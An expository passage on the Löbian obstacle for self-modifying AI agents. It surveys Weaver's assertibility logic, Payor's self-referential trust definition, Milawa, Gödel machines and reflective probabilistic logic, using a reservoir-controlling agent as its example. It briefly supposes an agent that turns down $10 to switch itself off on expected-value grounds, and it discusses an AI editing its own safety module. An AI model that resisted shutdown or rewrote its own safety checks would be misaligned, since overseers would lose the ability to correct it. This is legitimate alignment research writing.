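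A designer also can't tell M to ignore □ wherever it appears. PA proves that if it proved its own consistency, it would prove 0 = 1. Deleting both references to provability gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's solution is a second predicate, for which he borrows the philosophers' term "assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification of some kind, which need not be a derivation in one fixed formal system. Weaver writes this with a box as well, but to keep it apart from provability, let Wφ mean "φ is assertible". His main axiom, called capture, is

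φ → Wφ.

Other axioms let W combine with the logical connectives in natural ways. For example, if A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

Weaver gives up two familiar principles. The first is release, his name for the converse of capture, Wφ → φ. Accepting it would mean trusting every justification at once, including any that relied on release itself. The second is the law of excluded middle (every sentence is either true or false) for sentences that contain W.

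A version of the liar paradox shows why. Let Q be the sentence "Q is not assertible". If Q were true, capture would make it assertible, and then Q would be false. So Q is false. Release would let us continue. If Q were assertible, release would make it true, but Q is false, so it is not assertible. That is Q itself, so Q would also be true. Without release, the argument stops at "Q is false" and reaches no contradiction. Excluded middle would cause a different problem, by forcing us to conclude that a contradiction is assertible.

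Weaver then adds an axiom stating that all the system's main axioms are assertible. The system can now reason about an arbitrary proof line by line. The axioms are assertible, and the rule of inference leads only from assertible sentences to assertible sentences. It therefore proves a single general statement about its own proofs:

for every φ, □φ → Wφ.

Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the right-hand side is Wφ, not φ. Similarly, the system can prove that its consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent.

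The agent may also now act on Wφ wherever it could act on φ. This closes the gaps in the simple patch. If M proves that it could prove A(n) for every n, it can infer that every A(n) is assertible and then that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible, so it may act. If M proves "A is true or A is provable", capture covers one case and the general statement covers the other, so A is assertible either way.

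The designer takes the step from "assertible" to "true" when writing the rule, so the agent never takes it. The designer has some assurance in doing so, because if the arithmetical axioms of Weaver's system are true, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. Nor does it prove that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on to any depth. Consistent axioms would not be enough. PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but Weaver's system built on it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

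### Successors that act for themselves

The new rule still does not let the parent switch on a child that will operate the gates by itself. The parent can prove that if it switches on the child, then G is assertible. To act, it would need to prove either G itself or that the whole conditional "if I switch on the child, then G" is assertible. Weaver's axioms provide no way to move the assertibility operator W from inside a conditional to the front.

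Weaver first suggests letting the successor think but not act. The child would look for schedules and report them, and the parent, which can now act on such reports, would move the gates. An agent that rewrites itself could follow the same policy by leaving some of its own code unchanged. This might be good enough for a reservoir with one decision an hour. But the part of the system that acts can never improve, and every action has to go through it, which defeats the purpose if the successor is supposed to take over.

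His other suggestion lowers the standard for action. The child may run schedule b if it can prove "if I run b, then WG". The parent can then prove that switching on the child leads to WWG, meaning that it is assertible that G is assertible. So a parent whose standard for action is WWG can approve the child. But the child, whose standard is WG, can approve only a grandchild whose standard is G, and that grandchild can approve no one. The number of Ws falls by one in each generation, just as an agent with T+10 has a limited line of successors.

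Weaver stops the numbers from running out by leaving them undefined. He adds new symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ... to the theory, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end. The first agent's standard for action is G with κ₁ Ws in front, its successor's is G with κ₂ Ws in front, and every agent in the line can approve the next. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the axioms at once, because they can't keep decreasing forever. But any one proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and ordinary whole numbers can satisfy those, so the new axioms introduce no contradiction.

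All the agents now reason in the same system, and because the κs have no definite values, the agents' standards are effectively equivalent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He accepts that the construction is nonstandard, sees a similar nonstandard quality in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions, and suspects that the problem as they posed it has no standard solution. Before acting, the agent establishes that G is assertible at some number of removes, but this is rather hard to interpret because no one can say how many.

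### Payor's chocolate problem

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) gets an endless line of agents that act, without using a new predicate or undefined numbers. He adapts a toy problem from cousin_it's LessWrong post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone either offers a program X chocolate, or shows it the source code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. The designer wants X, and every program in every chain of successors from X, to take the chocolate.

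Payor first calls X good if it meets this description. Equivalently, X is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. His first program, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, Bot needs T to prove

for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

If Y refuses chocolate, "Y is good" is false, so the line above implies that T is consistent. A consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, so Bot rejects its copy, for the same reason that the reservoir program rejects its replacement.

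Payor then changes the definition. X is good₂ if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor Y that it accepts, T *proves* that Y is good₂. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves, which Gödel's coding allows. A commenter worried that many properties might fit the definition, so that an agent using one would reject an agent using another. He withdrew the objection when he realised that T can prove all such properties equivalent, by Löb's theorem.

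The new program, Bot₂, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good₂. To accept its own copy, it needs T to prove

for every Y, □good₂(Y) → □good₂(Y).

Both sides are the same, so T proves this immediately. Bot₂ accepts its copy, the copy can accept another, and no program in the sequence is weaker than the one before it.

The old difficulty has moved into the meaning of good₂. If Bot₂ accepts X, then T proves that X takes the chocolate. If X accepts Y, T proves only that T proves that Y takes it, and each further generation adds another layer. These layers resemble Weaver's Ws, but Payor's self-referential definition removes the need to count them. To conclude that every program in the line actually takes the chocolate, we have to assume that T is sound and remove the layers one generation at a time. T can't prove its own soundness, so Bot₂ accepts its copy without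 proving that the whole line will take the chocolate.

Payor checked whether his change works only between identical copies. Bot₂ accepts Bot and every program that Bot would have accepted. But it rejects a program that accepts Y when T proves that T proves that Y is good₂. To accept this program, Bot₂ would need T to prove □□good₂(Y) → □good₂(Y) for every Y. If T proved this for a Y that refuses chocolate, Löb's theorem would imply that T proves its own inconsistency, which a sound theory never does. Yet if T is sound, the rejected program is as safe as Bot₂ and differs only in accepting slightly more indirect evidence.

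Payor calls the result brittle and credits the idea to a comment that someone named Giles made thirteen years earlier. He thinks Bot fails because it looks for one proof of fixed length that later proofs of any length can be trusted. Bot₂ needs to show only that whenever a successor appears, there will be some proof that it is safe. Payor would prefer a general theory in which this followed without special care over definitions, and on his website he mentions work on models of proof to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

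In the reservoir example, a rule like Bot₂'s would let the parent switch on the child after proving that every schedule the child runs, and every successor it switches on, will come with a suitable proof in T. The parent can prove this from the child's code without working out which schedule the child will choose. If T is sound, the water will stay below the rim, but the parent still can't conclude that it will. So if the parent must also prove that the valley is safe before lifting a flood warning, the warning stays in force unless the designer relaxes that rule too.

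### Is the definition of trust at fault?

Morgan Rogers concluded that there was no Löbian obstacle. In Rogers's view, the original argument uses the wrong definition of trust.

Rogers distinguishes symbols from what they refer to. A theory is a set of rules for manipulating sentences, and whether its theorems are true depends on how someone matches the symbols to things in the world. The rules can't guarantee a good match. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason correctly from its rules and still be wrong about which moves its opponent can make. Rogers likens this to David Hume's problem of induction, since nobody can show by logic alone that their inferences about the world will hold. So any agent that acts on its reasoning already assumes, outside the theory it reasons in, that the reasoning is sound. The same assumption should cover any proof in that theory, no matter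 who found it. Rogers argues that a definition of trust is wrong if it implies that an agent does not trust itself.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, asked in the comments what such an agent would do differently. If the designer adds the assumption to the theory as an axiom, the agent reasons in T+1 and still cannot trust an equal. If the assumption stays outside the theory and doesn't change how the agent decides, the proofs in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft still hold. Rogers accepted those proofs but denied that they concerned trust in the right sense. Demski took trusting an agent to mean being willing to rely on it for important tasks, which the agent in the draft is not willing to do.

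When Demski asked for details, Rogers proposed that both agents might hold the extra assumption but accept only proofs in T. Demski objected that this either makes the successor weaker or leaves the parent unable to approve it. Rogers also thought that making sure a successor acts properly on what it has proved was a separate problem, but Demski thought any solution had to let the parent decide to delegate. Demski later said he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle to appear. He noted that the draft claimed only that Löb's theorem *seems* to create one.

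Rogers is right that the original rule holds the child to a stricter standard than the parent. The parent may open a gate because of a proof in T without showing that T is sound, but it must show that T is sound before letting the child do the same. If T is flawed in a way that makes the child dangerous, the parent is already dangerous. A designer can therefore reasonably give the child's proofs the same standing as the parent's, and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this. The obstacle comes from requiring the parent to derive the goal for itself, and an agent can keep using proofs without that requirement.

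But Demski is right that someone has to write the new rule. An agent that believes T is sound still won't switch on the child if its rule for action ignores that belief. Weaver and Payor each supply a rule that works, and Payor's Bot₂ is close to the agent Demski asked for. Their results also show that the details matter more than Rogers's argument suggests. The simplest version of Weaver's rule fails on statements about every number, and Bot₂ rejects a harmless successor because of one extra layer of provability.

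## Can designers avoid it by building only successors that are easy to verify?

Weaver and Payor change the rule that tells an agent when it may act on a proof. Software engineers suggest a simpler approach: keep the rule and build only successors whose safety is easy to prove. Jacob Steinhardt argued for this in November 2013, in an exchange with Benja Fallenstein. Steinhardt had published a method for verifying systems that face random disturbances, and he thought MIRI was ignoring a large literature. Researchers in program analysis routinely write software that proves facts about other software, despite a theorem that seems to forbid it.

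### Rice's theorem and program analysis

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof uses self-reference, much as Gödel's does. Consider programs that can compute for any length of time before printing a gate setting for the dam. Suppose a checker could correctly sort all of them into safe and unsafe. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, prints a dangerous setting if the answer is "safe", and prints a harmless one if the answer is "unsafe". The checker is wrong about this program either way. Fallenstein sketched an argument of this form during the exchange.

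The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so it allows the kind of program analyser Steinhardt described, which takes a program and a specification and returns a proof that the program meets the specification, a counterexample, or the answer "unsure". An AI that gets "unsure" for a change to its own code can try a different change. Another participant, who knew the field, added that researchers design programming languages in which undecidable cases cannot arise.

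Steinhardt's example was a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and calculates how well things are going. The AI is considering a new routine for choosing actions, and wants to confirm that after some point the new routine will always do better than the old one. Steinhardt suspected that this question was undecidable for arbitrary routines. But the AI could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. This produces a finite diagram, and a computer can answer questions about it by following the arrows.

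The same method works for the reservoir. Say the rim is at 100 metres, the water never rises more than 2 metres in an hour, and it falls by at least 1 metre an hour when every gate is fully open. A new routine checks the level each hour and opens every gate if the water has reached 90 metres. We can divide the levels into three groups: below 90 metres, from 90 to 92, and above 92. If the water is below 90 at one check, it can't pass 92 by the next. If it is between 90 and 92, the gates open and it falls. The water can't move from either of the lower groups to the top one, so water that starts below 90 metres never reaches the rim.

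A cruder diagram can raise a false alarm. Suppose debris would jam the gates if the water passed 97 metres, and the analyser puts all levels from 90 to 100 in one group. It will find a path in which the water reaches 99 metres, the gates jam and the water goes over the rim, although the water never actually gets that high. The method therefore rejects some safe routines. It still approves no dangerous ones, provided that the diagram includes every change that can happen.

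Steinhardt expected the objection that such proofs are too weak for an advanced AI. He replied that these techniques had been very successful with fairly complex systems, and that the AI could choose changes that suited the techniques. If that was not enough, designers could require every proposed change to come with some proof of its safety. The AI would then miss changes that are safe but not provably safe, but he did not think this was a serious loss.

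### The operator and the builder

Fallenstein answered that requiring a proof for each change was the obvious strategy, and that MIRI's work had started there. The difficulty comes from successors that will later approve changes of their own, not from undecidability. Everyone agreed that a verifier can handle many useful programs without handling all of them.

Two programs, an operator and a builder, could replace the reservoir program. The operator has a fast new search routine for choosing gate settings, but it opens every gate whenever the water reaches 90 metres, and it cannot alter its own code. The parent can prove both facts by reading the code. (One participant listed "the program cannot modify itself" among properties that are relatively easy to prove.) The argument from the three groups of levels then shows that the water stays below the rim. The parent doesn't need to consider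 what the operator will prove or which settings it will choose below 90 metres, because none of those settings can cause a flood. It can therefore approve an operator that is much better than itself at, say, saving water for the summer.

The builder starts with the same code for the gates, but it may replace any of its code, including the 90-metre rule, once it has proved in T that the replacement is safe. Call the replacement C. The parent can tell from the builder's code that if the builder installs C, then □(C is safe). To approve the builder, the parent must show that C is in fact safe. It cannot draw a diagram for C, because C does not exist yet. The builder might write it in ten years, using rainfall records that nobody has collected. The parent knows only that the builder will have proved C safe in T, so it needs □(C is safe) → (C is safe) for every possible C, and by Löb's theorem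 it can't prove that in general.

Steinhardt agreed that an AI could not approve a change simply because its modified self would do only what that self had proved safe. He said the proof "has to do some actual work", and accused MIRI of developing a subfield of logic to rescue a naive strategy when better ones were available. Fallenstein replied that Steinhardt was using the naive argument himself. People expect an AI that accepts only proven changes to stay safe because they believe that whatever it proves safe is safe. The designers of the first AI in a long series cannot study the millionth, which a far more intelligent system will have designed on principles they do not understand. They have to argue that the millionth will be safe because each AI in the series builds only safe successors. The first AI needs the same argument because it is in much the same position.

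Program analysis therefore does not already get round Löb's theorem. Steinhardt had pointed out that people can run an analyser on its own code and nothing special happens. That is true when they are checking whether the analyser ever reads memory it has not allocated, but it doesn't help establish whether every program the analyser approves is safe. Paul Christiano made the related point that simple Gödelian arguments rule out the desired proofs even for programs that only search for proofs, and that most interesting reasoners are harder to analyse than those.

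Fallenstein's reply does not show that anyone has to build the builder. Steinhardt said that every concrete case he could think of from his own work in AI and verification counted against the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only toy models in which the AI has an exact logical description of its environment, since nobody could write down a realistic self-rewriting AI of any kind. Another participant, who had written a verifier, gave a reason to expect operators to be too limited. In existing tools, a human programmer works out the structure of the proof and the software fills in the details, so an AI that could use only ready-made structures would have large gaps in its abilities.

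### A guard that never changes

A designer can also choose something between the operator and the builder. The program can replace its search routine any number of times, but the 90-metre rule sits in a separate guard that neither the program nor any replacement can alter. The parent can prove that at every hour, whichever search routine is running, the gates open if the water has reached 90 metres. The dam's safety follows by induction on the hours. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the guard responds to the water level and not to proofs. Each version can prove the same thing about the next in the same theory, so within these limits the design tiles.

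The guard could inspect code instead of water. T can prove that any routine passing the diagram test is safe, because the test is much weaker than T. An agent that installs only routines that pass this test, and never changes the test, can trust every routine it will ever install.

However, the agent cannot change the guard its designers chose. If engineers add a spillway that makes 97 metres safe, the agent cannot use the extra 7 metres until someone rewrites the rule. Some goals also have no obvious guard. Fallenstein's example was a distant descendant of today's AI that runs on whole solar systems of computing hardware and must avoid accidentally simulating suffering beings. Nobody knows how to state that requirement as a limit on a measurable quantity.

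One participant imagined an AI that bakes cakes with a robotic arm, in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may edit its own code if the module approves. The participant asked whether the module would forbid replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It would if it required a new proof that the whole edited program was safe, for the same reason that the reservoir program rejects a faster search. But a designer could let the module approve any edit that provably leaves the program's outputs unchanged, which would allow the replacement because both routines always return the same list. However, the participant's AI may also propose edits to the module itself. To approve a new module that will make different judgements, the old one has to trust judgements it cannot predict, as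 the builder does.

### Milawa

Jared Davis built Milawa, a program that finds and checks mathematical proofs and replaces part of its own reasoning while keeping to a fixed standard (*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, 2009). It starts from a simple checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most basic inference steps. People can inspect Level 1 and convince themselves it is correct, but proofs in such small steps become enormous. Level 2 also accepts some larger steps. For example, regrouping "(A or B) or C" as "A or (B or C)" takes eight steps at Level 1 and one at Level 2. The levels continue up to Level 11, where a single step can apply a sequence of strategies, such as splitting a problem into cases and simplifying each one.

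Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how the program changes checkers. Its kernel, 1,700 lines of code, installs a new checker only after the current one has accepted a proof of the "fidelity claim":

for every φ, if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then Level 1 accepts some proof of φ.

If □φ means that φ has a Level 1 proof, this is the statement (the new checker accepts φ) → □φ. The reservoir parent could prove the same kind of statement about a child that stays within the parent's standard. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the statement is not the soundness schema □φ → φ.

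Davis planned the argument in an existing prover called ACL2, using about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas, and then redid it in Milawa. A Level 1 proof of the fidelity of Level 11 was far too large for his computers to construct, so he had Level 1 check the proof about Level 2, Level 2 check the proof about Level 3, and so on. Moore, Davis's supervisor, stresses in his summary *Milawa* that nobody has to generate the Level 1 proof of a formula that the advanced prover accepts, because Davis proved that it exists.

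So once an advanced checker accepts φ, the kernel records φ as a theorem based on a proof that a proof of φ exists. If Milawa's logic were unsound, it might prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts falsehoods. Davis did not rely on Milawa to rule this out. He compared a prover that vouches for itself to a person answering the question "Do you ever lie?", and defended the logic with an ordinary mathematical proof for people to read. Davis and Myreen later proved the logic sound in HOL4, a separate prover with a more expressive logic. They also proved that the kernel follows Milawa's logic and that the software underneath runs the kernel correctly, down to the machine code. Their result still depends on HOL4 and on the hardware behaving as their model predicts.

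Someone could add a Level 12 or a Level 1,000 to Milawa because every checker is verified against Level 1, whereas an agent with T+10 runs out of successors. But no level can prove anything that Level 1 could not prove with enough time and memory. The new checkers make proofs shorter without making the theory stronger, and users cannot redefine the kernel.

Milawa's task is also easier than the reservoir program's, since Milawa only has to accept provable formulas, while the reservoir program has to keep water behind a dam. To use Milawa's design for the reservoir, an engineer would make the code that moves the gates permanent and have it run a schedule b only when the current checker accepts a proof of φ_b. The agent could keep replacing the checker by proving a fidelity claim for each new one. This improves on Weaver's suggestion that successors think while an unchanged part of the system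 acts, because the unchanged part no longer has to check every proof in small steps. The agent still can't change its theory, its goal or the code that moves the gates.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design with far more freedom. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains axioms about its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and its utility function, which measures success. One part of the program deals with the outside world while another searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would give higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When the search succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite. At first, the machine can start a rewrite only through an instruction that checks for such a proof. But a rewrite may replace all of the software, including this instruction and the proof searcher.

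Schmidhuber proves that each such rewrite is the best available, in the sense that waiting for a better one would give lower utility. If the machine kept its current program, it would go on searching and might find other rewrites later, so the required proof already compares the present rewrite with all of those. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation could expose any false comparison. Otherwise the axioms must also be sound, because consistent axioms can prove falsehoods. As with Milawa, people make the assumption from outside the system.

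The machine has to prove only that a rewrite is better than carrying on, not that it achieves some goal. This is easy in one of Schmidhuber's examples, where the machine starts with a general problem solver that needs a very long set-up phase, but the best strategy in its environment is to press a lever repeatedly. A short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing. Like the operator, the new program has one job whose results are easy to calculate.

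A rewrite that will make further rewrites is more like the builder. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. Each will come with a proof, but to conclude from this that they will be good, the machine would have to trust its own axioms.

Schmidhuber writes that a proof in favour of a rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites that rewrite affects, so the levels of self-improvement collapse into one. This is true of any proof the machine finds, but it makes such proofs harder to find, because the machine must show that the later rewrites will be good. By Löb's theorem, it cannot in general infer this from the fact that they will have proofs.

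The Gödel machine is allowed to change any part of itself, but it may seldom be able to, because it must ignore improvements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts this requirement, and he accepts that in some environments the machine will never prove any improvement. He also argues that Rice's theorem matters little in practice, because a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime. But a limited lifetime doesn't help with the builder's problem unless the machine can work out all the later rewrites in advance.

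### Running the successor in simulation

Another participant in the 2013 discussion asked why the agent should prove anything about its successors when it could test each candidate in a simulated environment, as in a proposed design called GOLEM. Code analysis could help find situations in which the old and new programs behave differently, and if that failed, the agent could sample situations at random. The participant suggested that MIRI was overcomplicating the problem, like the Americans in the apocryphal story who developed a space pen while the Russians used a pencil. Someone replied that the simpler tool has its own risk, because a pencil can start a fire in a spacecraft.

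Löb's theorem does not apply to this method, because the agent never infers that a statement is true from the fact that its successor will prove it. For the operator, simulation is close to ordinary engineering. The agent could run it against a century of recorded floods, but the argument from the diagram is stronger because it also covers unrecorded floods.

The builder is much harder to test. Its choice of a replacement in ten years' time depends on what it learns before then, so the simulation would have to supply that information, then test the replacement and whatever the replacement builds. To follow the whole line, the parent would have to do all the thinking it wanted to hand over to its successors. In practice, the parent would run a limited number of trials, conclude that the builder is probably safe, and trust it without proof. Later systems inspired by the Gödel machine similarly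 test their rewrites instead of proving them.

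## Does reasoning with probabilities remove it?

An agent can install a successor because its trials went well, without requiring proof. To many people who hear about the Löbian obstacle, this seems to resolve it completely. Nobody is certain of their own reasoning, and an agent that is 99 per cent confident in its reasoning can act on it without first proving it sound. In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers calls switching to probabilities, where Löb's theorem fails, the foremost proposed way around the obstacle.

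The objection is strong, as the reservoir program shows. Suppose the parent acts on probabilities. For every schedule b, it assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to the goal G (the water stays below the rim), given that the child runs b. To find the probability of G if it switches on the child, the parent multiplies each of these figures by the probability that the child will choose that schedule, and adds the results. The total is at least 0.99. The parent hasn't used the soundness schema. It also hasn't had to show that the child will avoid every disastrous schedule, because a schedule the child is very unlikely to choose hardly affects the total.

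The agent offered $10 to switch itself off also does better with probabilities. It might estimate that staying on has a 99 per cent chance of earning $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $5,000. Staying on is then worth $940 on average, so the agent turns down the $10, even though it can't rule out making the worst decision. A probabilistic agent can also learn from experience. If twenty years of gate settings backed by proofs in T have never caused a flood, it can count this in favour of T, whereas the original parent can't use the record.

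This assumes that an agent can consistently have such confidence in its own reasoning. The assumption needs checking, because the soundness schema looks just as harmless, and no consistent theory to which Löb's theorem applies can prove its own soundness schema. We therefore need to see whether Löb's argument still works when "provable" is replaced by "at least 99 per cent probable".

### Löb's argument at 99 per cent

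Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to the sentence φ. Say that the agent believes φ, written Bφ, if P(φ) is at least 1 − e, and take e = 0.01. Assume that the agent's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the usual rules and give every theorem probability 1. As in the original proof, Gödel's coding supplies a sentence L for any φ, such that

L ↔ (BL → φ).

L amounts to "if I believe this sentence, then φ". The argument needs three assumptions:

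- Strong introspection: whenever the agent believes a sentence, it is certain that it believes it.
- Knowledge of introspection: the agent is certain that it has strong introspection and that its probabilities are coherent.
- Trust: the agent gives a probability of at least 0.99 to "if I believe φ, then φ".

The derivation then runs as follows.

1. Suppose the agent believes L. By introspection, it is certain of BL. Since L and BL together imply φ, the agent must give φ at least the probability it gives L. So it believes φ.
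2. Because the agent knows about its introspection, it can follow step 1 for itself. It is therefore certain that BL → Bφ.
3. L is false only if the agent believes L and φ is false. By step 2, the agent would then believe φ while φ was false, and trust limits the probability of that to 0.01. So P(L) is at least 0.99.
4. The agent therefore does believe L, and by introspection it is certain of this. As in step 1, φ gets a probability of at least 0.99.

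The argument works for any φ, so it applies both to "opening every gate at once is safe" and to its negation. The agent then gives each of them a probability of at least 0.99, which no coherent agent can do. So lowering an agent's confidence from certainty to 99 per cent does not by itself avoid Löb's argument.

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it believes doesn't help much either. Suppose that when it believes a sentence, it is only 99 per cent sure that it does. If it gives 99 per cent to "if I give φ at least 98 per cent, then φ", the same steps show that it must give φ at least 98 per cent.

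A coherent agent must therefore give up at least one of the assumptions. Trust is a poor candidate because, when φ is 0 = 1, it requires only that the agent be 99 per cent sure that it does not believe 0 = 1. Any agent that knows it is coherent meets this requirement, because it knows that it gives 0 = 1 a probability of zero. Such an agent must instead give up either strong introspection or its certainty that it has strong introspection.

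Strong introspection requires the agent to know which side of 0.99 a probability falls on. Suppose we weaken this slightly, so that an agent that gives φ at least 0.99 is certain that P(φ) is above 0.98, above 0.989, above 0.9899 and so on, but may doubt that P(φ) reaches 0.99 itself. Step 1 then fails, because L depends on whether P(L) reaches 0.99 and the agent is no longer certain that it does. Using a sentence with a lower threshold only moves the problem to that threshold. The agent's margin of uncertainty about P can be as small as we like, as long as it is not zero.

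The sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample to a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, so the escape that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 is more than a gap in one derivation. An agent that knows it is coherent is certain that it doesn't believe 0 = 1, so it is also certain of "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem would then require it to believe 0 = 1, but it doesn't. A consistent theory, by contrast, can never prove that it doesn't prove 0 = 1.

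### A logic with slightly blurred self-knowledge

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász built a logic around this kind of inexact self-knowledge. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a "loophole" in a theorem by Alfred Tarski, which shows that a language like that of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In the new logic, the agent's language contains a symbol for the agent's own probabilities, and they satisfy a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

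if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.3, the agent is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but may be unsure whether P(φ) is at least 0.3. The intervals must be open, excluding their endpoints. A comment under *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes the condition with ≤ in place of <. That version can't be right, because if both endpoints were 0.3, the agent would have to be certain that P(φ) is both above and below 0.3.

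To see which assumption this agent gives up, let φ be 0 = 1 again. L then amounts to "I give this sentence less than 0.99". If P(L) were below 0.99, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of L. If P(L) were above 0.99, the agent would be certain of that too, and would give L zero. Both cases are contradictory, so P(L) must be exactly 0.99. The agent then believes L, but gives a probability of only 1 per cent to the fact that it believes L. So strong introspection fails, though only at the threshold.

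Here an agent believes a sentence φ if P(φ) is at least 0.99. If it believes φ, the probability that φ is false is at most 0.01. If it does not believe φ, it is certain of that. In both cases it gives a probability of at least 0.99 to "if I believe φ, then φ". This holds for every sentence, so an agent can consistently have 99 per cent trust in each of its present beliefs.

The logic also gives a different answer to Henkin's question. If a sentence H states that its own probability, P(H), is at least 0.99, the reflection principle allows P(H) to be any of 0, 0.99 or 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse such sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

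Kakutani's fixed-point theorem can be used to show that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every sentence at once. For any coherent assignment P, we collect the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement placing one of P's probabilities in an open interval. P satisfies the principle if it belongs to its own collection. Every assignment in the collection gives L probability 1 if P(L) is below 0.99, and 0 if P(L) is above it. This jump could prevent any P from belonging to its own collection. But when P(L) is exactly 0.99, the principle doesn't fix the probability that P(L) is below 0.99, so the collection includes assignments that give L any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.99. Kakutani's theorem applies to collections that behave this way and guarantees that some P belongs to its own.

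The theorem shows that P exists but doesn't give a way to calculate it. No program can calculate P, or even estimate every P(φ) to within a quarter. Suppose one could, and let D be a sentence stating that the program's estimate for D is below one half. The program eventually prints a number, so T can prove or refute D by tracing the calculation. If the estimate is below one half, T proves D and P(D) is 1. Otherwise T refutes D and P(D) is 0. In both cases the estimate is wrong by at least a half.

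An agent that satisfies the reflection principle also cannot believe that it does. Let Z be the sentence "I give this sentence less than probability 1". If P(Z) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of Z, which would make P(Z) equal to 1. So P(Z) is 1, which means the agent is certain of the false claim that P(Z) is below 1, although the error is smaller than any amount it can name. The agent can repeat this argument and see that if it is coherent and satisfies the principle, then P(Z) is 1. But it gives zero probability to P(Z) being 1, so it must also give zero probability to being coherent and satisfying the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* is named after this result. The agent can trust each of its beliefs separately, but it must reject the exact general claim that they are coherent and satisfy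 the principle. A sound theory that cannot prove its own soundness is in a similar position.

A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the LessWrong post that announced the result, also objected that nobody had shown the probabilities to be definable in the agent's own language. The reader suspected that the result might otherwise depend on a second, outside language. The post itself said that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved, and that resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

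Computability matters especially for successors. An agent that already had the ideal P would have no more thinking to do, so it would gain little by delegating to a successor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski makes a similar criticism of reflective oracles, a closely related construction. These oracles allow a kind of "prophecy", in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any other, including itself, and an agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do.

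Philosophers handle the threshold differently. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* restates introspection with a truth predicate: if it is true that the agent assigns φ a probability of at least 0.99, then the agent is certain that it does. This builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some self-referential sentences are neither true nor false, so introspection does not apply in those cases. The drawback resembles that of Nik Weaver's system, which drops the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility.

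### Logical inductors and their later beliefs

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced logical inductors in 2016. A logical inductor is computable, but far too slow for practical use. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences it has not yet proved or refuted, and improves them day by day. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the probabilities as prices in a market where each sentence is a stock, while a slow process of deduction keeps revealing new theorems. By definition, no polynomial-time trader (one whose computing time does not grow too fast as the days pass) can make unlimited profit in this market while risking only a limited amount.

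The condition affects how an inductor treats its own future beliefs. Suppose it cannot yet calculate a far-off digit of pi and gives a 10 per cent probability to the digit being a 7, but knows that it will have calculated the digit by some later day. If it trusts its later beliefs, its current probability that the digit is a 7, conditional on its later probability being above 99 per cent, should also be about 99 per cent or higher.

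*Logical Induction* proves a theorem of this kind, called self-trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also states it. For fixed p and δ, it reads

E_n[ 1(φ_n) × Ind_δ(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p) ] ≳ p × E_n[ Ind_δ(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p) ].

Here φ_n is the sentence for day n, P_f(n) gives the inductor's probabilities on a later day f(n), and E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n. The term 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. Ind_δ tests whether the later probability exceeds p, but rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a range of width δ instead of jumping at p. The symbol ≳ means that any amount by which the left side is less than the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

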